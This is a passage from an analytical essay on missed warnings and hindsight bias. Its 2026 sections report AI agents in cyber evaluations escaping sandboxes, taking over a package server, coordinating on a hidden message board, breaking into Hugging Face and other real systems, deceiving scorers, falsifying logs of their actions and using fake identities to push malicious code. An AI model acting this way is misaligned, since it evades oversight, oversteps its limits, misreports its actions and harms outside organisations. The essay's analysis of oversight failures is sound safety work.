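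Differences of opinion are a more promising remedy, but the results conflict. In one version of their experiment, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that half of each group would lean towards B and half towards C, hoping that disagreement would bring out the merits of A. Of these groups, 12 percent chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups in which everyone leaned towards B, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, ran a larger experiment with 135 groups of three and found that groups whose members began with different preferences made better decisions. A community that agrees on which dangers matter therefore has some reason to worry about its agreement, even if its members talk freely.

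All these experiments leave out what may be the most important problem, which is that nobody in the group has the necessary fact. The psychologists made sure that each group had all the facts it needed between its members. If none of the evaluators in a room has heard of the water regulator's filing, no method of discussion will bring it up. If insularity does harm, this is probably how, and more outsiders would help, but merely enlarging the group would not. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* says that bigger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the time on what everybody knows. An engineer from a water company who joins a call of twenty evaluators may sit through an hour on benchmark scores and never mention how long his updates take. Nicholson and colleagues list one remedy that improved both the exchange of information and the decision,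 which was telling everyone who knew what. With the engineer, this could be as simple as introducing him properly and asking him about updates.

None of this research shows whether AI safety is more insular than other fields. One could apply Swanson's test by counting how often papers on AI safety and papers on, say, industrial control systems cite each other. A low count would not prove much without a comparison, because specialists in every field mostly cite one another, which Swanson thought kept science manageable. Even a complete absence of citations would show only that a connection could have been missed. The case for more contact with other fields, and for the standing teams of technical analysts that some people propose, is therefore reasonable but rests mainly on analogy. The stealth aircraft case also suggests that a useful outsider may work on the same subject in another country.

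### DeepSeek, from May 2024 to January 2025

In the DeepSeek case, the AI specialists had the facts that other people lacked. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, with a paper on how it had made the model cheaper to train and run. One method, "mixture of experts", divides a model into many small parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Another compresses the data that the model stores about earlier text, so that it needs less memory.

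The company released V3 with a technical report on 26 December 2024. R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. Technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits V2 with proving both money-saving methods. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, or about 5.5 percent. DeepSeek's engineers report that it performed comparably to the leading American models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mixture of experts was also known outside China. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it through a Google system of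 2020, a model called Mixtral in January 2024 and a paper by DeepSeek itself that same month, and concludes that "with 20/20 hindsight" V3's design was not a surprise.

#### The $5.576 million

The V3 report's introduction gives the number that became famous. DeepSeek's engineers added up the hours they had used each H800, an Nvidia chip, and multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

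| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The engineers used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion, for a total of 2,664,000 chip-hours. With 2,048 chips running day and night, that takes 54 days, which is consistent with their report that the main training took less than two months.

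A specialist can also check whether the hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter in use, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Dividing by the hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. An H800's theoretical maximum is nearly 1,000 trillion at the usual precision, and about twice that at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. Real training runs always fall well short of the maximum, as this one does, so the hours are believable.

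The total leaves out a great deal, as the engineers state. It covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The table also has no line for salaries or for collecting the text. Nor does it include R1. The engineers trained V3 partly on the output of a model from the R1 series, so some version of R1 already existed, and whatever it cost is not in the 5,000 hours. (This also means that anyone who read the V3 report in December could have learned of R1 about three and a half weeks before its release.)

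These omissions matter much more than the assumed rent. At $3 an hour, the total would still be surprisingly low, at $8.4 million. If the research and trial runs took nine times as many hours as the official run, the total at the assumed rent would be about $56 million, though nobody outside the company can say whether nine is a good guess. A company that bought the 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would spend about $61 million before training anything.

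People nonetheless compared the $5.576 million with many other sums. As late as August 2025, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compared "approximately $5–6M" for V3 with about $100 million for GPT-4o, in a passage that mentions none of the exclusions. The comparison is fair only if the $100 million also covers only the rent for a single successful run.

#### A missed implication or an overreaction?

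According to one reading, the important facts had been public for weeks or months, specialists understood them, and everyone else caught up on 27 January. The dates fit this fairly well, since the market fell 32 days after DeepSeek published the cost figure and more than eight months after it published the main methods. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, although people who say afterwards that they weren't surprised deserve some scepticism.

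The facts about chips also look like a hidden profile. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections between chips, to comply with the American export rules of 2022. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023. The V3 report describes at length how DeepSeek's engineers overcame the slow connections. An AI engineer might read those pages as skilled technical work. An official who worked on the export rules knew why slow connections were supposed to matter, but would probably not have read a section on communication kernels. Together they could have worked out that the 2022 rules had delayed Chinese AI less than Washington hoped, whether the project had cost $6 million or $60 million.

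According to the other reading, investors panicked because they took the rent for one training run to be the price of competing with the leading American companies, and concluded that nobody would need so many chips. Even a correct figure would not have supported that conclusion by itself. If training becomes cheaper, companies may buy fewer chips, or they may train bigger models, sell to more customers and end up buying more. Nvidia's shares were back at their old level by the summer, which fits this reading but hardly proves it, because so much else happened in those months.

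We can't tell from the share price which of the two readings is right, because it doesn't show why people sold. Shares should have fallen in December if the cost figure was the news, or on about 21 January if R1's abilities were. Instead, they fell after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart and the story was widely covered. EntreMed's shares similarly rose when an old result reached the front page. Some investors may also have sold because they expected others to.

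The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different people. Officials who had counted on the chip rules had missed something already in print, and to catch it they would have needed help from someone who understood how chips communicate. Many investors probably overreacted, at least to the cost figure. To avoid that, they needed only to read the next sentence of the report, which lists what the total leaves out.

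## From a correct reading to a decision

Someone may read a document correctly, combine it with the right facts from elsewhere, and still change nothing. Their analysis may reach a person who has the power to act but disagrees, or who agrees but fixes a smaller problem. Suppose the evaluator gets her memo on the compression table to the water regulator, and he only reminds utilities to choose strong passwords, which leaves them about as exposed as before.

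### Betts on leaders and cures

Betts thinks most decisive failures happen at this step. He argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that authorities often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, so nobody can cleanly separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of policy. He also thinks many of the causes are dilemmas rather than faults that someone could fix.

A Senate committee found that decision-makers tended to read the latest raw reports instead of the finished analysis, and this habit contributed to the American failure over Cyprus in 1974. The failure before the October war of 1973 was largely the reverse, because people disregarded new warning signs that contradicted a finished analysis. A rule that decision-makers should trust the analysts would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second.

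Betts was equally doubtful about reorganisation. He lists six reforms for Israeli intelligence that Shlaim discussed after the 1973 war, such as a special adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. He pairs each with an American equivalent that already existed or had recently existed, yet the Americans had also failed to foresee the war.

Betts thinks the usual procedural cures are either impractical or do harm as well as good. Worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous explanation, works like a very low threshold and so produces false alarms. Multiple advocacy gives every serious view a capable advocate in front of the leader. Betts objects that equally strong advocates help wrong arguments as much as right ones, and that a leader who isn't an expert will struggle to choose between experts who disagree. These procedures also take time that leaders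 don't have. Betts writes that even in a brief junior post at the National Security Council, he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his job.

This is a strong argument against expecting to eliminate failures, but a weaker one against trying to reduce them. A procedure with drawbacks may still be worth using. Failures also don't always happen because leaders dismiss a correct estimate. Before India's nuclear tests, most American analysts shared the officials' expectations, so the officials had little to overrule.

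### Dahl on attacks that failed

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, studied intelligence successes as well as failures in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He found that general warnings were common before attacks that succeeded but did little good. Defenders prevented attacks when they had specific intelligence about what was coming and leaders who were receptive to it.

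The Battle of Midway was an intelligence success. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike next and roughly when, and Admiral Nimitz placed his carriers to meet it. His warning was more precise than the one Admiral Kimmel had received six months earlier, a "war warning" of landings thousands of miles from Hawaii. But Nimitz had also taken over the fleet just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which would make most people receptive to warnings. So we can't tell from Midway how much the precision of the warning contributed and how much the memory of Pearl Harbor did.

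Betts and Dahl disagree less than it first appears, since both think a warning depends on the person who receives it. Dahl is more hopeful because analysts can make warnings more precise, but this is hard to do with public documents. A system card can report what a model did in tests, but not whom it will harm or when. By Dahl's standard, nearly everything in a system card is a general warning, and a reader who wants action has to make it specific herself.

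### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, and it ran them in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped through a shared server that supplied software packages and was reachable from inside the sandbox.

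Two other organisations soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes these attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known harm.

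The sequence also includes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July. The dates of Anthropic's own incidents come from IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*.

| Date in 2026 | What was public | What only the developer or tester knew, or had in its records |
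|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The Mythos Preview card describes an escape from a sandbox | |
| April | | The earliest of the runs in which Claude models entered real systems. Anthropic has the logs but has not noticed |
| 12–13 May | AISI reports that a newer Mythos Preview has completed both of its simulated network attacks | OpenAI's agents start leaving messages for one another |
| 26 May | | OpenAI's agents reach the internet. Around this time, one of its teams sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
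| 27 June | | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package server, replaces it and resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker | |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI discloses on the 21st that its models were responsible | New alerts on the 19th lead OpenAI to the connection a day later |
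| 23 July | | Anthropic suspends its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | The Opus 5 card includes AISI's judgement of what the model can attack | |
| 25–28 July | | AISI's agents act against real people and organisations. AISI notices on the 28th |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report | |

The April row shows why "what the developer knew" can mislead. Anthropic had the evidence for months before anyone there looked for it, much as a public document can go unread. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything either.

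### Fourteen days at OpenAI

The clearest failure to act on a correct reading happened inside OpenAI. Responders traced the 27 June alert to an ExploitGym run. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, they correctly recognised that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route through the network. But on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

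A week later the agents overloaded the server. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found, reported them to the software's maker and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the replacement server came online.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The leaders therefore made a fairly sensible decision about a compromised server without knowing that the agents had been cooperating to compromise it.

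OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The on-call staff have some excuse. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is not obviously alarming, because hacking is its task, and OpenAI does not say how many other alerts they were handling. The alert itself reported only a scan of the research network, but by the time staff advised against stopping, responders had traced it to a particular evaluation and server. By then the warning was about as specific as warnings get. In Dahl's terms, it lacked a receptive decision-maker. Betts wrote about presidents and cabinets, but here the on-call staff had the relevant authority, at least for a day.

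OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, and who may pause an evaluation. This addresses what went wrong, but Betts would expect it to have drawbacks. If every attempt to get round a boundary goes to a senior person, and agents make many such attempts, she will soon have a long list to read every day. Betts also names the "atrophy of institutional reforms" among the reasons failures recur, and a rule written in August 2026 will be hardest to keep after a year without an incident.

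### Was it in the system card?

*It was in the system card* (Bax, 2026) argues that nobody needed to be surprised in July. Bax writes that Anthropic and AISI had measured the dangerous capability accurately and published the results in the Opus 5 card before the harm occurred. In Bax's account, the information didn't reach the people who needed it, because one team writes up what a model can do, another decides how to contain it, and nothing connects them.

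Bax reports the card's figures correctly. In a test on an old version of Firefox, Claude Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 221 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5 and 22 for the older Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of attacks with many stages, Mythos 5 solved 47.0 percent and Opus 5 solved 33.7 percent. The card also contains AISI's judgement, as Bax quotes it, that Opus 5 is "capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security" and that the two Mythos models are about as capable.

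The card was published on 24 July, too late to warn anyone about the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had ended eleven days before. It was also too late to prevent Anthropic's incidents, which had begun in April, and the company had suspended its cyber evaluations the day before the card appeared. Bax treats the profile in the card as having come true six days later, on 30 July, but that is when Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

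That leaves AISI's evaluation. The card came out on a Friday and the agents' unsanctioned activity began on the Saturday. Somebody outside AISI would have had to reach page 44, see what it implied for a test they may not have known about, and persuade the institute to change its plans overnight. (Bax gives the interval as four days in one place and six in another, apparently by counting to the end of the activity and to Anthropic's disclosure.)

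The capability doesn't quite match either. AISI's judgement applies where a model "has already gained access to the network", and its simulations had no active defenders. By Bax's account, in the most serious sequence at AISI, an agent invented several identities and tried to talk the maintainer of a real open-source project into approving malicious code. Deceiving a stranger is a different skill from moving through a badly protected network, and the AISI passage does not mention it. Anthropic's incidents match better because the models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords, although they had to gain access themselves.

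Bax also argues that the reassuring assessments were about "the models that were not the problem". Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber evaluations, had published three such assessments between 26 June and 16 July, each describing a model that struggled to coordinate or sustain a long attack. One covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 agents took part and ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* also attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions at AISI to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 to Mythos 5. At least one of the reassuring assessments was therefore about a model that did cause problems, which is more troubling than what Bax describes.

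His complaint about routing still holds, and AISI is the best example. AISI knew its own results without Anthropic's card. It had already reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by 13 May a newer version had done so in 6 of 10, and had also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. More than ten weeks later, AISI ran its July evaluation with some safeguards off and deliberate access to the open internet. Pinsent Masons reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do there. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

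Anthropic's staff knew how capable their models were, but they were wrong about a network setting. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open.

### The April card

Bax's complaint is reasonable, but it is about the wrong card. The Mythos Preview card came out 95 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face and 109 days before AISI's incident, which was enough time for an organisation to change how it ran its tests.

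It describes how an early version of the model escaped a sandbox after a simulated user told it to get out and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few approved services, but the model used that access to reach the wider internet and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

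Other passages strengthen the implication. Outside testers judged the model able to carry out complete attacks on small company networks with weak security, and AISI later said something similar of Opus 5 in July. Anthropic also ran 24 hours of safety checks before allowing wide internal use, and it admits that they missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model. A team planning a cyber evaluation could have concluded that an agent could get out through approved services, that it may go beyond its instructions once it is out, and that a short test beforehand won't settle whether it will.

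There were also good reasons to be less worried. The model had been instructed to escape, unlike in the July escapes. Anthropic notes that the model did not reach its own weights (the numbers someone would need to run a copy elsewhere) or any internal system. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions. The outside testers also found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. An engineer at OpenAI could have read that in April and decided that careful configuration was enough, but by July OpenAI's agents were finding flaws that nobody had known about.

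People read about the escape soon after Anthropic disclosed it, whereas the ROME passage went two months without an audience. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported the escape on 10 April, *How scary is Claude Mythos?* retold the sandwich story for an audience interested in AI risk, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treated it as evidence about whether people can keep control of such models. But *Incident 1613* (2026) shows that the AI Incident Database created its entry for the escape only on 30 July, 114 days after Anthropic disclosed it and on the same day as Anthropic's new disclosures. For most of that time, people apparently saw the escape mainly as part of a story about an impressive model, rather than as an incident.

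The April card therefore supports a limited version of the claim that "it was in the system card". It gave other organisations good reason to check for ways out of their test environments and to watch agents more closely during long tests. It did not contain enough information to predict what happened at Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that a team that took the card seriously would have found the specific flaws the agents used.

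### What surprised an investigator

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at its premises examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, report on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

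Cotra had seen the early reports before she started, and she afterwards listed five things she had got very wrong.

The first was scale. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers.

Cotra was also surprised by how much the agents communicated. She had read that they were "leaving notes" for each other, but she supposed that a reporter had garbled something routine, such as the summaries an agent writes for itself during a long task. An expert saw a public clue and dismissed it because she had a more ordinary explanation.

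Her third surprise was the motive, because she had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours. But the agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's report still describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so someone who read only that report would have a simpler picture of the motive.

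Some agents showed what Cotra calls altruism towards peers, accepting a greater risk of failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. She also found that agents had tried hard to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful disguises, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

No public document could have reported these facts before the intrusion, but at least two of them had published precedents. In the April card, Anthropic says that early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions. It also describes one training episode in which the model privately considered how to keep something from a grader. Someone who knew those passages should have been less surprised that agents would deceive a scorer and hide what they had done. Nothing in either card suggests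 that hundreds of agents would organise themselves across separate tests, or that agents would risk their own scores for the others.

The best early evidence of cooperation was in OpenAI's records from May. Even identifying the motive required seeing the agents' private reasoning, because the traffic into Hugging Face would have looked much the same to an outsider whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer. Better reading of public documents could have helped with the decision about containment, but a better account of what the agents were doing required access to those private records and reasoning.

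### Does it matter who gives the warning?

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from early August 2026, begins by noting that little about these incidents was new. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The April escape came next. None of these led to much in Washington. But on 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* later reported a subpoena from Alabama.

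The essay suggests that the July incidents drew attention partly because organisations with authority said they mattered. The details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security firms, and the April escape was "buried deep" in a card of more than 240 pages.

This is probably partly right. The EntreMed case showed how strongly people can respond to an old finding once it appears in a more prominent place. But the essay's first example counts against it. Anthropic itself presented the Chinese operation and the story made front pages, yet Congress responded with only one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. "Buried" is also too strong a word for the April escape. Anthropic described it in a section with "highlight" in the heading, and the same card explained why the company was withholding the model from general release.

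The July incidents differed from the earlier ones in several ways. Hugging Face was a named victim that had announced the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. The agents had acted without a human attacker, unlike in the Chinese and Mexican operations, and they had found new flaws, as the essay acknowledges in a note. A second developer then disclosed its own incidents within nine days. Any of these differences could have influenced a politician, and a handful of cases isn't enough to tell how much the messenger mattered. To find out, someone would have to give similar officials the same finding from different sources and compare what they did.

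A warning can also be harder to believe because it comes from an authoritative source. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. A company that says its model is dangerous is also telling people that the model is powerful, so a sceptical official may find an unknown security firm easier to believe.

Letters from politicians are a poor measure of whether a warning worked. Anthropic's response was more useful for containment. It suspended its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI's disclosure, reviewed 141,006 past runs, and found trouble in six of them. OpenAI's disclosure was authoritative, but it was also specific enough to give another developer an obvious thing to check in its own logs, which the April card was not.

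AISI could read the same OpenAI disclosure four days before its own agents began to misbehave. The disclosure may have seemed irrelevant because it described agents breaking out onto the internet, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. To apply the warning to its own test, AISI needed to ask what its agents would do once they were online.

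## Separating real misses from hindsight

People who say that a community missed a public warning may only be showing that they know what happened next. Wohlstetter wrote of Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal "is always crystal clear". Anyone who opens *Let It Flow* today to read about the mining agent can turn straight to page 15, but a safety researcher in January 2026 had more than 34 pages in front of her and no reason to start with that one. The BJP's manifesto poses the same problem, because one pledge among six now seems far more important than the other five.

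### What knowing the outcome does to people

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes that remark in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced his research. His experiments measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of the earlier evidence.

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the British suffered from the climate and their officers learned caution only after some defeats. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes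 as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. The table shows the average estimates of the English-speaking students.

| Outcome of the war | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
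| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four events and more than 350 students at two Israeli universities. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more probable on average than students who had read no outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

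The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew-speaking version, students who thought the British had won gave the remark about the officers' caution an average of 5.78, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. This is probably the more worrying result for anyone investigating a missed document, because they have to judge which passages should have stood out.

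Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. Fischhoff told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. He asked 94 more to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, and those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had.

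Some of this adjustment can be reasonable. Fischhoff points out that a judge who had seen several such wars could properly learn from the result of another. Analysts did learn something about the BJP from India's tests, but it is a mistake to think they could have known it in April.

Hindsight bias is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. With groups of equal size, this means a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Two failed, and one, with 890 people, succeeded and found a larger effect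 than the 1991 average. So hindsight bias is a good reason to be suspicious of a claimed miss, but not to reject every such claim.

### The cases that nobody studies

An investigator with no hindsight bias could still be misled by her choice of cases. Ikani (2025) writes in *Beyond the binary* that researchers who study warning have mostly analyzed single failures, while successes are harder to see and often stay classified.

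Suppose a historian studies 20 disasters and finds that a public document had pointed to 18 of them. This tells us little until we know how often similar documents appeared when no disaster followed, which the 20 case studies can't show. Say the disasters came out of 1,000 tense situations. If similar documents also appeared in 60 percent of the 980 that ended quietly, then 606 situations had such a document and only 18 of those, or 3 percent, ended in disaster. A reader who ignored the documents would have lost very little. If they appeared in only 5 percent of the quiet situations, the figure is 18 out of 67, or 27 percent, and ignoring them was a serious mistake.

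Studying only disasters also leaves out the warnings that worked. If officials act on 80 of 100 sound warnings and prevent the harm, a historian who looks only at the other 20 will conclude that officials never listen.

An analyst who compared the BJP's nuclear pledges with India's tests would have counted 1996 as a false alarm, although Vajpayee had approved a test that year before withdrawing the order. Analysts need to know a good deal about private decisions to count such cases correctly.

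### A test for a real miss

A claim that readers missed something is much more convincing if it meets four conditions:

- The document was public early enough for someone to act on it.
- A competent reader could have drawn the inference from what people knew at the time.
- Some readers did draw it.
- A rule that would have caught this case would not have produced more false alarms than people could bear.

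The best protection against hindsight is finding readers who wrote down the inference before the outcome was known. One such reader proves little, because with enough people making predictions, somebody will have predicted almost anything. If no reader drew the inference, the miss is unproven, but it may still be real, since perhaps nobody opened the document.

The rule also has to be one that a sensible person might have adopted in advance. By March 2026 it was easy to think of rules that would catch the ROME passage and nothing else, such as one based on its page number, 15, and the wording of the report's title.

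| Case and implication | Public in time? | Could a competent reader infer it? | Did anyone? | Bearable false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India 1998: the BJP might well test | Yes, by 96 days | Yes, but not the date | The American ambassador, by a later account | Yes, since few parties close to power make such a pledge |
| DeepSeek: China could compete despite the chip rules | Yes, by 32 days for the V3 report and over eight months for V2 | Yes, with knowledge of both AI engineering and the rules | Many AI researchers, by later accounts | Probably, but nobody has counted similar papers that led nowhere |
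| ROME: an agent may misuse its owner's computers unprompted | Yes, to ask questions, but no later harm is known | Partly, since the cause is still unclear | Nobody known before March | Yes, if a computer search finds the passages |
| April 2026 card: agents may escape from test environments | Yes, by 95 days | Yes, but not how or where | Commentators did, but no tester is known to have acted | Yes, since developers seldom report escapes |

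India is the strongest of these cases. ROME is the weakest because nobody has identified any harm that reading the ROME passage earlier would have prevented. All four count as real misses only for the modest inferences in the table, not for predicting when or where the event would happen.

The evidence that anyone drew these inferences is also rather weak. A Pentagon official told Fair about the ambassador's warning after the tests, and the claim that R1 didn't shock AI researchers was also made after its release. The Nixon study gives reason to doubt both. A cable from the ambassador, or a researcher's post from December 2024 explaining what V3 meant for the chip rules, would be much better evidence.

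### Success and failure by degrees

A verdict of "miss" or "no miss" also doesn't show where things went wrong. Ikani proposes grading a warning separately on three dimensions. The analytical grade depends on how accurate and timely the assessment was, the process grade on how well the warning reached the people who could act, and the political grade on how open those people were to it. Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. Ikani applies this scheme to three cases, using 23 public records.

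| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

US intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's computers. When an FBI agent called the committee, the switchboard operator transferred him to a general help desk, and nine months passed before the committee fully cooperated. Calling the whole episode an intelligence failure would lead reformers to fix the analysis, which had worked. Judging the analysis separately from how the warning was passed on would also help with the June 2026 alert at OpenAI, where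 responders correctly identified the message board but the leaders who needed to know about it were unaware.

Ikani also judges the quality of a warning separately from what happened afterwards. American agencies warned that Russia might invade Ukraine in February 2022, and the Biden administration believed them. Ikani counts this as a success even though Russia invaded.

Grading by degrees does not remove the problem of hindsight. Ikani chose three cases in which the danger arrived, and graded them knowing that it had. The British government had ranked a pandemic among the country's gravest risks, but it expected influenza, whose impact it scored at 5 out of 5, compared with only 3 for a new infectious disease. If the next pandemic had been influenza, the same planning might have earned a much better grade. For Crimea, Ikani mentions a poll of 905 international relations scholars, taken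 just before Russia intervened, in which only 14 percent thought intervention was likely. That poll is better evidence than most later interviews because nobody can revise the answers in hindsight.

### Forecasts that people wrote down in advance

A few researchers have scored large numbers of judgments that people recorded before they knew the answers. Because these judgments cover uneventful cases as well as disasters, scoring them avoids much of the selection problem.

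*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts later checked what had happened. The analysts had been on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. They were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied. When they erred, they were usually too cautious. The correction that best fitted the data raised a 75 percent forecast to about 90 percent.

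Friedman found almost the opposite. His article *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses about 63,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials answered surveys at four military education programmes. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

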